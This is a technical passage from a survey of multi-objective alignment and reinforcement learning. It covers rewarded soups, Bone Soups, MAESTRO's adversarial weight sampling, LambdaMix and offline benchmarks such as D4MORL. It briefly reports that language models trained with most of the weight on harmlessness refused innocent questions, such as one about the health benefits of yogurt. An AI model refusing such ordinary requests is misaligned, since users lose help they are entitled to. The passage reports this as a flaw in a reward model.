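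They tested the correction on school mathematics problems with one expert for accuracy and one for brevity. Generating three responses instead of one raised accuracy by 0.8–1.2 percentage points and shortened the answers by 11–26 tokens. With experts for helpfulness and harmlessness, generating 17 responses made the answers more harmless but less helpful, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weight settings. The correction targets the reward minus the penalty, so a lower raw score does not prove that it failed, but a user who cares only about the rewards would have done better without it at those settings. Long responses are also harder to correct, because if the two-token example repeats many times within one response, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length.

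The uncorrected method did well in Shi and colleagues' own experiments. They combined experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model. With equal weights on the three rewards, the method achieved a total reward 12.8% higher than averaging the experts' parameters did. It did worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness against humour.

They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two general models of 13 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a programming test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models, but it beat all three on a reasoning test. The product rule gives no guarantee here because the models had no common reference, so a developer would have to test each setting.

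### Averaging the experts' parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the experts' parameters instead of their outputs. If θᵢ is the list of numbers that defines expert i's network, the network for weights w is

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Mθ_M

The developer stores M experts but runs only one averaged network, so each response takes no more compute than with a single model. When w changes, the developer only has to average the experts again using the new w.

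A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason for averaging the experts' parameters to work. For example, changing the sign of two matrices inside an attention layer can leave a network's behaviour unchanged because the signs cancel. Shi and colleagues point out that averaging the original and altered networks would still break that layer. Rame and colleagues therefore start all experts from the same pre-trained network, which tends to keep their parameters close together.

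Rame and colleagues' first working hypothesis is that the averaged network earns at least the weighted average of the experts' returns on every reward. This is a weak requirement, because picking an expert at random would meet it. In the dosing example, choosing A or C with equal probability returns 5.25 at w = 0.5, less than the 5.5 from always using C and well below the 6.5 from B. The second hypothesis, that the averaged networks achieve the best possible trade-offs, is the one that matters for regret. They prove that both hypotheses approximately hold for a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and otherwise rely on experiments.

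In those experiments, averaging usually came close to retraining. The scores below are the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for retraining at several weights. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and retraining 1.186, and on image captioning both scored 0.140. Averaging did better than retraining on an image-generation task, but on a walking humanoid, a policy trained at the midpoint was slightly better than any average of the policies trained at the two extremes.

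On the captioning task, averaging the experts' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters but doubled the compute needed to run the model.

### Training the experts at skewed weights

Xie, Zhang and colleagues keep the averaging but move the training weights inwards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the reason with a model that has just two parameters, x and y, and these rewards:

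r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts for the two rewards are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (2, 0). But r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁, so the best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6). The average has a regret of 0.9. If the experts instead train at weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), their average is about (2, −0.58), and the regret drops to 0.0006.

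Bone Soups therefore trains each expert with most of the weight, such as 0.7, on one reward and splits the rest among the others. It then solves for the mixing proportions that make the experts' training weights average to the user's weights w, since w can no longer serve directly as the proportions. With experts trained at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a weight of 0.6 on the first reward requires 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second. A weight of 0.9 requires 150% of the first and −50% of the second, so the method has to extrapolate beyond both experts.

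Using skewed experts can improve results at intermediate weights but worsen them at extreme weights. In the two-parameter example, a user who cares only about r₁ would get 300% of one skewed expert and −200% of the other. The resulting point is about (1, 0.06) and has a regret of 0.87, while the ordinary expert for r₁ has no regret. A developer who expects mostly extreme weights would do better to train the experts at the extremes.

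Like rewarded soups, Bone Soups stores M experts, which must share an architecture and starting point, and runs one model made by averaging them. To choose the skew, Xie and colleagues try main weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training for a fifth of the usual number of steps, and keep the weight that performs best. The table gives average weighted returns in their tests with 7-billion-parameter models.

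| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.70 | 1.83 | 2.11 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.89 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.89 |

Multi-objective decoding had only a small advantage over rewarded soups here and did worse on one trade-off, a weaker result than Shi and colleagues reported. Rewards-in-Context, a conditioned method, scored highest on the summaries, at 2.03, but lowest on the other two trade-offs. On a question-answering task with a smaller model, Bone Soups improved on rewarded soups by only 0.03–0.05.

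Skewed training may not explain the whole improvement. Bone Soups also has a final step that moves the averaged parameters further from the starting model, and Xie and colleagues found that this step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other two methods lack this step and might also have gained from it. Lee and colleagues omitted it from their 2026 comparison because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. In that comparison, a single conditioned model did better than both kinds of soup on two assistant trade-offs.

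Training on a mixture of rewards can also produce a better policy for one of them than training on that reward alone. In the question-answering task, the expert trained mainly on factuality was more factual than the one trained only on factuality. The single-reward run drifted from its starting model faster and had to stop earlier. Xie and colleagues suggest that the other rewards offset errors in the factuality reward model.

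### Combining diffusion planners

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) applies the product rule to control tasks where the learner trains only on recorded data. Its planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible sequence of future states remains. A second network then predicts the actions that lead from one planned state to the next.

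Training and planning take four steps:

1. Train one diffusion model on all the recorded data. This is the reference.
2. For each reward, take pairs of recorded sequences and label the one with the higher total.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the reference on each reward's labels, with a penalty for departing from the reference.
4. At test time, run all the copies at every noise-removal step and add up their outputs in proportion to w.

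The addition in step 4 follows from the product rule, because a diffusion model's output approximates the slope of the log probability and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The result is an approximation, much like mixing token by token, because the rule applies to finished plans while the method adds outputs for plans that still contain noise. Adding noise to the product of two distributions generally gives a different result from multiplying their noisy versions. No training run uses mixed weights, and a developer can add a reward later by training one more copy.

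Li and colleagues tested the method at 501 evenly spaced weights on D4MORL, a collection of recorded movements by simulated robots. The table compares the method's hypervolume with the best hypervolume among four methods they describe as trained without preference information.

| Robot | TORA | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 6.21 million | 5.52 million |
| Running | 5.71 million | 5.59 million |
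| Swimming | 31,700 | 31,900 |
| Walking | 5.16 million | 5.10 million |

TORA's fronts were largely similar to those of MODULI, a diffusion planner that receives the weights during training, although TORA covered slightly less on the four-legged robot. These hypervolumes show that TORA can produce a wide range of trade-offs, but they don't show whether users get the trade-off they ask for.

In six tasks with a safety limit, one expert maximized reward and another minimized safety costs. TORA stayed within the limit on all six and had the highest reward of any safe method on three, including one near-tie. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, it earned a reward of 0.16, while OASIS, another safe method, earned 0.60. Li and colleagues chose the weights for each task by trying several and keeping the safe setting with the highest reward, but a hospital with only past records could not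 run such trials on its patients.

The method also works poorly when outcomes depend heavily on chance. The product rule favours whole sequences with high rewards, even when those rewards came from luck. A planner for the clinic might choose a drug because some recorded patients responded unusually well, although it cannot control how the next patient responds.

### When a compromise is missing from the experts

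Without a penalty, experts trained on single rewards can lack the information needed to find a compromise. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses, whose rewards are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). One expert always gives the first response, and the other always gives the second. With equal weights, the third response is best. Swapping the rewards of the last two responses would make the fourth best without changing either expert, so no rule that uses only the experts can determine which of the two to choose.

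Generalized policy improvement could solve this problem because its successor features cover every action, not only the ones each expert chooses. But it would need accurate estimates for responses that neither expert gives, and those estimates are hard to learn.

A penalty keeps some probability on the compromise, but each expert still samples the compromise less often as it improves on its single reward. It then has fewer chances to correct the compromise's probability if that probability is wrong. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, training either expert lowers the compromise's probability from 33% to 0.7%.

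Training at the extreme weights is therefore most promising when the reference already produces good compromises and the experts stay fairly close to it. Language models often meet these conditions, since a pre-trained model can usually write an answer that is both helpful and careful. The D4MORL recordings probably do too, because they include movements made under many different weights. A robot that must discover a new gait to be both fast and efficient is a harder case, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

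As in optimistic linear support, a developer can check whether the experts are missing a compromise by training one more policy at the weights where the experts' weighted returns are equal. If the new policy clearly beats the combined experts at those weights, the developer can add it as an expert. The product rule works with any training weights that average to the requested ones, so for w = 0.75 the developer could combine the policies trained at 0.5 and 1 in equal parts.

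## Language models: which weights to sample in training

When each expert model is trained on only one reward, a separate rule has to combine the experts to handle trade-offs between rewards. A language model conditioned on the reward weights can be trained on those trade-offs directly, so its developer has to decide how often to sample each combination of weights during training.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

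The simplest way to give a language model the weights is to write them in the prompt, which requires no extra model parameters. In MAESTRO, the method by Lee and colleagues that trains against an adversary, every prompt opens with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and then the user's question.

During training, the developer draws w, writes it into the prompt and rewards the answer with w·r. The reward models receive only the question and the answer, so an answer's separate scores do not depend on w. Suppose a refusal scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, while a detailed answer scores −1 and 2. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness, the refusal gets a reward of 1.4 and the detailed answer gets −0.4. With 20%, these rewards swap. The model can get 1.4 in both cases only if it chooses its answer according to the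 weights.

When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, a model trained this way listed deer, ducks and rabbits with all the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use a similar prompt but learn from pairs of answers. In their method, MO-ODPO, the model writes two answers to each prompt x′, which includes the weights. The answer with the higher weighted reward becomes y⁺ and the other becomes y⁻. Training then minimizes

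−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x′) / πref(y⁺ | x′)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x′) / πref(y⁻ | x′)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and πref is the model before training. The loss falls as the model makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely than they were at the start.

As Lee and colleagues point out, this loss depends only on which answer has the higher weighted reward, so w matters only when it changes which answer wins. If one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness and the other scores 0.4 and 0.6, the first wins whenever helpfulness has more than 0.44 of the weight. If one answer is better on both, it wins at every w, and the pair gives no information about how to respond to the weights. The threshold also depends on the scale of each reward. If the helpfulness scores were ten times as large, the first answer would win whenever helpfulness had more than about 0.07 of the weight. Gupta and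 colleagues therefore rescale every reward to run roughly from 0 to 1.

### The best concentration depends on the rewards

Both methods draw training weights from a Dirichlet distribution. Gupta and colleagues tuned its concentration parameter on two benchmarks, using Google's PaLM 2 models. On Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, a value of 1.0 worked best. On TL;DR, where the model summarizes Reddit posts and is rewarded for overall quality and factual consistency, 0.7 worked best.

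The wrong concentration caused opposite failures on the two benchmarks. On Anthropic-HH, low concentrations produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On TL;DR, high concentrations produced summaries that clustered around a single trade-off. Each failure makes sense on its own, since a low concentration rarely samples balanced weights and a high one rarely samples weights that strongly favor one reward, but this does not explain why each benchmark showed only one of the failures.

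The difference between concentrations of 0.7 and 1.0 is larger than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues round every weight to one decimal place. If they round to the nearest tenth, a concentration of 1.0 gives a weight of exactly 0 in 5% of draws and exactly 1 in another 5%. With 0.7, each of these weights comes up in about 9% of draws, so the model trains on a single reward almost twice as often.

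Lee and colleagues kept the conversations and the base model fixed and changed one of the rewards. They trained on HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH) with concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. A concentration of 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where it covered only a narrow range of trade-offs. Lowering the concentration to 0.5 widened that range. A developer therefore cannot choose one concentration for a model or a dataset and reuse it for other rewards.

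Conditional Language Policy, a method published in 2024, keeps separate parameters for each reward and mixes them according to w. Lee and colleagues report that its developers had already found that a baseline with the weights in the prompt was particularly sensitive to the sampling distribution and followed the weights better as the distribution narrowed. But narrowing does not always help. On HH-RLHF, the narrowest of the three distributions, with a concentration of 5, was the worst choice for humour and helpfulness.

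### How MAESTRO moves the distribution

MAESTRO adjusts the concentrations during training instead of fixing them beforehand. They all start at 1, which spreads the weights evenly. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw eight questions and a separate w for each from the current distribution, and let the model answer them.
2. Compare each answer with the other seven on every reward. A comparison contributes σ(r − r′), where r and r′ are the rewards of the two answers. This is 0.5 for a tie and 0.88 for a lead of two points. The average over the seven comparisons is a soft rank between 0 and 1.
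3. Multiply an answer's soft ranks by its weights and add them up to get its score, R.
4. Update the concentration αᵢ of each reward, as set out below, so that weights with low scores become more likely.
5. Draw 64 questions with weights from the new distribution, and train the model on the answers with PPO. This step uses the raw weighted reward, not the ranks.

The update in step 4 is

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ), where gᵢ = average of (R − R̄) × (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ])

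Here R̄ is the average score in the batch, E[log wᵢ] is the expected value of log wᵢ under the current distribution, and η is a step size, set to 0.1 for two rewards. If answers with an unusually high log wᵢ get below-average scores, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ rises. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every concentration positive.

For example, when both concentrations are 1, E[log wᵢ] is −1. In a batch of four answers, two have equal weights and score 0.1 below the average. The other two have weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and score 0.1 above it. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, which is above −1, so the equal weights count as high for both rewards. Both gᵢ are −0.026, and both concentrations rise by 0.26%. The distribution becomes slightly narrower around the centre, where the scores were low. If the equal-weight answers had scored above average instead, the distribution would have spread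 slightly towards the ends.

### Keeping the adversary off a single weight

The average return is linear in the probabilities of the weights, so an unrestricted adversary would put all the probability on the w with the lowest return. The model would train only on that w until another became the worst, and training would then switch to that one.

Lee and colleagues prevent this by restricting the adversary to Dirichlet distributions with concentrations between 0.001 and 100. Even with both concentrations at 100, the weights vary, with about 95% falling within 0.07 of 0.5.

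The price is that the adversary can no longer reach the exact worst case. Suppose that moving w by an L1 distance of d changes the weighted return by at most L × d. The lowest average return that the adversary can find then exceeds the true lowest return by at most

L × ( √(M/(α_max + 1)) + 2M α_min/α_max )

where M is the number of rewards and α_min and α_max are the limits. With two rewards and Lee and colleagues' limits, this is 0.14L. Lowering the upper limit from 100 to 10 would raise it to 0.43L, and using ten rewards with the original limits would raise it to 0.31L.

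In the dosing example, L is 5 for perfect switching among A, B and C, so the bound is 0.70. The actual drop in average return is much smaller. The lowest return is 6.375, at w = 0.375, and a Dirichlet distribution within the limits can lower the average to about 6.44.

The lower limit on the concentrations keeps the variance of the estimate of gᵢ finite. As a concentration approaches zero, some weights get so close to zero that their logarithms are very large negative numbers, which makes the estimate too erratic to use. Even with the limit, the variance of log wᵢ can reach about a million at a concentration of 0.001.

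A Dirichlet distribution over two weights also has at most one peak between the ends. If the model did badly near both 0.2 and 0.8 but well elsewhere, no setting of the concentrations would focus on those two regions alone. The adversary would have to pick one or spend much of the training on weights where the model already does well.

### Results with Llama-2-7B

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on three datasets. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails contain questions for an assistant, and those in BeaverTails are mostly harmful. TL;DR contains Reddit posts. When there were two rewards, they evaluated each method at eleven evenly spaced weights. The table lists the worst weighted return first and the average weighted return second, both averaged over five training runs.

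| Method | BeaverTails, harmless–helpful | BeaverTails, humorous–helpful | TL;DR, summary quality–faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.293, 0.976 | 0.349, 0.995 | −0.274, 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407, 1.124 | 0.665, 1.232 | **−0.184**, 0.645 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024, 0.828 | −0.049, 0.901 | −0.244, 0.331 |
| Panacea | 0.315, 0.766 | 0.196, 0.766 | −0.618, **0.670** |
| MAESTRO | **0.760**, **1.320** | **1.084**, **1.505** | −0.282, 0.604 |

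On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lead is far larger than the variation between runs. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its worst return was 0.760 (standard deviation 0.029), compared with 0.407 (standard deviation 0.018) for Bone Soups, the next best. MAESTRO also had the smallest gap between its highest and lowest returns on both pairs of rewards. Its average return was the highest too, so the small gap does not come from ignoring the weights.

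The table leaves out the most informative comparison, a separate policy for each weight. Lee and colleagues trained eleven such policies for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the scores of these policies would give a rough estimate of V\*(w) and so of MAESTRO's regret. However, they report the results only as plotted fronts, where MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate policies. A single model cannot beat the true optimum, so the separate policies must be below the optimum wherever MAESTRO is ahead.

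Training the conditioned model took 8.95 GPU hours, against 101.94 for the eleven policies and between 18.5 and 20.4 for the other methods. One ordinary policy took about 9.3 hours, so the conditioned model took no longer to train than a model for a single trade-off. The time saved over training a stored set depends on how many policies the set needs. Kim and colleagues' method for choosing language models kept between three and six, and training four policies at 9.3 hours each would take about 37 hours.

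On the summaries, MAESTRO ranked fourth of the five methods in worst return and third in average return. It led in hypervolume (1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups), but by much less than the variation between its own runs.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little the two summary rewards conflict. They used two reward models to score answers that the language model wrote before reward training, then counted how often both ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Chance agreement would be 50%. On BeaverTails, the rewards agreed on 26% of pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness and 36% for humour and helpfulness. On TL;DR, they agreed on 44%. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weight, and even separate policies differed only slightly.

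Weak conflict explains the short front, but not why Bone Soups had a clearly better worst return on the same rewards. The degree of conflict also does not predict where MAESTRO helps most. MAESTRO's lead in worst return was larger for humour and helpfulness (0.42) than for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.35), although the second pair conflicts more.

### How much of the gain comes from the adversary

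The methods in the table differ in much more than how they choose training weights. Rewards-in-Context learns from labelled examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and the two soups average separate experts. Comparing MAESTRO with fixed concentrations on HH-RLHF is a better test of the adversary, because only the distribution changes. MAESTRO covered about the same range for harmlessness and helpfulness as a fixed concentration of 5, with a somewhat better trade-off at each point. For humour and helpfulness, it did substantially better than all three fixed concentrations.

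Lee and colleagues show this comparison only in plots and leave the fixed distributions out of their five-run tables. They also did not test a fixed mixture, such as half the weights from a concentration of 5 and half from 0.5, which would train on both the centre and the ends. Even if such a mixture did as well as the adversary, the adversary would still save some tuning, because trying three fixed concentrations takes about three times as long as one MAESTRO run.

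MO-ODPO, a similar competing method that puts the weights in the prompt and samples them from a fixed distribution, is missing from the table because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its results. They found no runnable code, so they wrote their own version and tried several learning rates, concentrations and values of β. Its fronts stayed collapsed even after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their setting, in which they trained small adapters, while the original work trained all the parameters of a larger model. Model size may not fully explain the failure, because Gupta and colleagues also got a well-spread front from a smaller PaLM 2 model. Panacea is also a reimplementation, so its weak results may partly reflect the new code.

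In the theory behind MAESTRO, an adversary minimizes the average weighted return, but the actual update differs. An answer's soft rank depends on the other seven answers, whose weights come from the same distribution, yet the update treats those seven as fixed. Lee and colleagues therefore call the update a heuristic rather than an unbiased gradient.

Ranking also removes information about each reward's overall level. In each comparison, one answer gains what the other loses, so the soft ranks for a reward average exactly 0.5 in any batch. The adversary can find weights under which the policy does worse than under others in the batch, but it cannot distinguish low return from high regret.

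The signal is also noisy, because each of the eight answers responds to a different question, and a low score may come from a hard question instead of a hard trade-off. Such errors should average out over many updates, but one pass through the 30,000 training questions in BeaverTails allows only about 470. If every update were like the one in the four-answer example, the concentrations would end at 3.3, far below the limit of 100. Lee and colleagues do not report the concentrations reached in training, so it is unclear whether the adversary moved far from an even spread or mostly stayed close to it.

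Their other tests suggest that the details of the score matter little. Replacing the soft ranks with rewards rescaled by their known minimum and maximum hardly changed the fronts, and neither did making the comparisons sharper or softer. With ranking, though, the developer doesn't need to know each reward's range in advance. Removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt had a clearer effect, as the model then covered less of the front near the ends.

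### Unseen reward models and a new pair of rewards

On both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, MAESTRO kept its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness under the unseen reward models that made Rewards-in-Context collapse. Its lead therefore does not depend on the particular reward models it trained with.

The test also showed a fault in the harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the trained models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one penalized them. Every method's front therefore got worse at the harmless end, and no choice of training weights could have prevented this. Refusing is usually right for the harmful questions in BeaverTails, so Lee and colleagues consider that dataset the cleaner test.

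Lee and colleagues also tested each trained model on a pair of rewards not used in its training, changing only the text at the start of the prompt. They asked a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness, and did the reverse with another model. The transferred models traced most of a front, covering a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that models trained with MAESTRO learn a general ability to act on stated weights.

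The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because helpfulness was in both pairs, so only one reward was new. The prompt describes helpfulness as thorough and detailed, while the humour reward favours brief and casual replies. A model that had only learned to write less when helpfulness has a low weight might therefore score better on humour. Training on humour and helpfulness and then testing on harmlessness and faithfulness would rule out this explanation.

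### A fixed schedule on newer models

Much newer base models may follow weights in a prompt more easily than Llama-2-7B, or may need a different way of receiving them. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) trains Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its method, LambdaMix, adds one small adapter per reward to a frozen model and mixes the adapters in proportion to w, which also weights the rewards. Unlike the experts in a soup, the adapters train together, on answers that their mixtures produce.

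LambdaMix cycles through four weight vectors, with no adversary: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. Training always starts with equal weights, and a fixed formula then quickly moves the vectors outwards. By update 30 of 500, the vectors for the extremes already give 97.5% of the weight to one reward. The randomly drawn vector also drifts towards an extreme, so most of the later training takes place near weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Even so, the model gave a graded range of trade-offs at eleven test weights, which suggests that mixing the adapters makes up for much of what the schedule leaves out.

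The table shows how far the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards each moved across the test weights for the 9-billion-parameter model. The last three rows show versions of LambdaMix that keep one or both uses of w at equal weights during training.

| Training method | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.776 |
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 | 0.874 |
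| Only the mixture varies | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.814 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.138 | 0.175 | 0.796 |
| Neither varies | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.820 |

Varying the reward weights alone gave no better coverage than keeping them equal throughout training, as expected when the policy does not take the weights w as input. Dynamic Reward Weighting adapts the weights during training but also produces a single fixed policy. On the two larger Qwen models, at least one LambdaMix setting scored higher than Dynamic Reward Weighting on both rewards.

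The weights in the prompt had little effect here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' results, but the prompts differed. Karouzos and Aletras labelled the weights only with names such as "pku_helpfulness", without the descriptions that helped MAESTRO near the ends. They trained on about as many answers as in one pass through BeaverTails, but with a learning rate a tenth as large. Their baseline may therefore have needed a clearer prompt or more training rather than a different architecture.

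The wide range also worked on a task with rewards that a program can check. The 27-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems while following instructions about format or length. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. Neither trend reversed at any step. On Olmo 3, however, a method that routes between separately trained experts had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both this task and the helpfulness task.

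Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO, and Lee and colleagues did not test jointly trained adapters. A direct experiment would keep LambdaMix's adapters and replace its schedule with the adversary. If the fronts stayed the same, how the weights enter the model would matter more than how often training samples each one.

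## Test weights outside the training range

Users may ask for weights that never came up in training, no matter how the developer sampled the training weights. The policy has to interpolate if the new weights lie between training weights, and extrapolate if they lie beyond all of them. With three or more rewards, "between" means inside the convex hull of the training weights, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

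A clinic interpolates if it trains at w = 0 and w = 1 and then treats a patient at 0.5. It extrapolates if it trains on weights from 0.7 to 1 and then treats a patient at 0.2. Whether a clinic interpolates or extrapolates does not by itself determine how well the patient does. The first clinic finds C and A but misses B, which is best at 0.5. The second learns to prescribe A, which is still best at 0.68, just outside its training range, but has a regret of 5.6 at 0.2.

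In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one language model on a finite list of weights that includes the extremes, where a single reward has all the weight. Every possible w then lies inside the convex hull of the training weights, so they argue that extrapolation cannot arise. They tested the model on two pairs of rewards, with four small groups of random weights for each pair. The returns followed the order of the requested weights perfectly in all eight tests, while Rewards-in-Context had rank correlations between 0.6 and 1. This is good evidence that the model can interpolate, although returns in the right order can still be far below the best possible. Including the extremes also doesn't guarantee good results, since the clinic that misses B trains at both extremes.

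Interpolation has one mathematical advantage, which is that convexity gives an upper limit on V\* between the training weights. Optimistic linear support uses this limit. If the clinic trains at 0.7 and 1, where V\* is 7 and 10, the limit at w = 0.8 is 8. Policy A returns 8 there, which proves that it is optimal without another training run. Beyond the training weights, convexity gives only a lower limit on V\*, so a much better policy may exist.

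### Why the methods fail differently

A is the best policy at every weight from 0.7 to 1, so a clinic that trains on those weights may never try B or C. Suppose B and C returned only (7, 0) and (2, 1) at a second clinic. Training on weights from 0.7 to 1 would produce the same policy at both clinics, but at a weight of 0.2 the first clinic should switch to C and the second should keep A. No learning method can distinguish the two clinics using only experience with A.

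A stored policy at least has a known limit on its regret, which depends on the distance to the nearest training weights. If every return lies between 0 and 10, the clinic can calculate a tighter limit before treating anyone. No policy can score above 7 at w = 0.7, so a policy that returns 10 for freedom from side effects can return at most 5.7 for efficacy. That policy would score 9.1 at w = 0.2, where A scores 2, so A's regret is at most about 7.1, which is still a large loss.

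A planner with an accurate model of the environment would find C as soon as it received w = 0.2. But the model must be accurate for gentle doses, and records of patients who all received strong doses cannot ensure that.

A conditioned network has neither safeguard. Its behaviour at 0.2 depends on how its learned function extrapolates beyond the training range. It may keep choosing A, or it may do something bad at every weight. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) describes a conditioned policy for a resource-gathering game that became too aggressive at extreme weights and ended its episodes early.

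### Recordings made under wide and narrow spreads

Researchers have mostly tested unseen weights in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced the D4MORL benchmark for this purpose. It contains 1.8 million recorded episodes from six simulated robot tasks. Five tasks have two rewards, such as speed and saving energy, and one has three.

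For each episode, Zhu and colleagues drew w and ran a policy from an existing collection. They chose the policy whose returns were closest in proportion to w, which is not always the one with the highest weighted return. In the dosing example, efficacy makes up 54% of B's total return and all of A's. An efficacy weight of 0.7 is therefore closer to B, although A has the higher weighted return at that weight. The weights attached to each recording are therefore only a rough guide to the weights at which its behaviour is best.

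The "expert" recordings come from following the chosen policy exactly, and the "amateur" ones from disturbing many of its actions at random. There are also three spreads of weights. The wide spread is even over the weights considered achievable, and the other two favour the centre. With two rewards, the narrow spread covers only weights from 1/3 to 2/3. The medium spread still reaches the ends, but half its draws fall in that middle third.

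Zhu and colleagues trained a family of policies called PEDA on these recordings. A PEDA policy predicts the recorded action from the state, the weights and a target for the future return on each reward. Someone has to supply that target at test time, and no policy could achieve the highest recorded return on every reward at once. PEDA therefore uses linear regression to estimate suitable targets from w. This can fail for unseen weights. At the clinic that trained on weights from 0.7 to 1, every recorded return vector is (10, 0), so the regression would also predict (10, 0) at 0.2.

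The table shows hypervolume, in millions, for amateur recordings of a running robot.

| Spread of weights | Recorded behaviour | PEDA, transformer | PEDA, simpler network | Plain imitation with weights as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5.68 | 5.69 | 5.77 | 5.46 |
| Medium | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.77 | 5.44 |
| Narrow | 4.21 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4.75 |

The medium spread barely lowered scores, while the narrow spread lowered the simpler network's score by 17%. All three learned policies still scored well above the narrow recordings, so they must have reached some trade-offs that the recorded behaviour did not. Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on only one task.

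### Gaps and missing edges

*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng et al., 2024) tests missing weights more directly. It sorts the D4MORL episodes by the weight on the first reward and deletes 30% of them in one of two ways. The "Shattered" datasets lose 10% around each of three evenly spaced points, which tests interpolation. The "Narrow" datasets lose 15% at each end, which tests extrapolation.

MODULI is a diffusion planner that takes the weights and target returns as inputs. When given weights missing from the training data, a plain version of the planner tended to produce a plan for the nearest weights in the data. MODULI therefore adds a second network, the slider, trained to estimate how the planner's output changes when the weights change slightly. For missing weights, the planner starts from the nearest weights in the data and moves towards the requested ones as it removes noise, adding the slider's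 estimated change at each step.

The slider extends a local trend, which makes sense if a robot's movements grow steadily larger as the weight on speed increases. It would not help the clinic that trained on weights from 0.7 to 1. The best treatment is the same throughout that range, so the slider would have no trend to extend, and the clinic would still prescribe A at w = 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues measured return deviation, the gap between the returns at the missing weights and the best returns predicted by a network trained on the complete expert data. A lower deviation is better. The table gives the results for expert recordings with two rewards, and "PEDA" is the simpler network.

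| Robot | PEDA, gaps | MODULI, gaps | PEDA, edges | MODULI, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 160 | 140 | 370 | 250 |
| Running | 100 | 70 | 290 | 170 |
| Hopping | 1,100 | 220 | 1,370 | 2,420 |
| Swimming | 16 | 6 | 39 | 10 |
| Walking | 650 | 150 | 1,450 | 280 |

MODULI did better than PEDA everywhere except at the edges for the hopping robot. Its hypervolume was higher even there (20.4 million against 19.8 million), so hypervolume alone would not have revealed the problem.

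MODULI's deviation was larger at the edges than in the gaps on all twelve pairs of expert and amateur datasets, typically about twice as large. The missing weights at the edges are also further from the data, so this does not prove that extrapolation is harder in itself. If the episodes are evenly spread over the range, a weight inside a gap is at most 5% of the range from a recorded weight, while one at an edge can be 15% away, and the average distance is three times as large at the edges. Deleting a single block of 30% from the middle would allow a fairer comparison, because it would give the same distances as the two missing edges.

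The difficulty of these tests also depends on the task. In the dosing example, with weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, some recordings of each treatment (A, B and C) would remain after either kind of deletion. A learner could do well on both tests by copying the treatment recorded at the nearest weight. It could pick the wrong treatment near a breakpoint, but the mistake would make little difference to the reward there.

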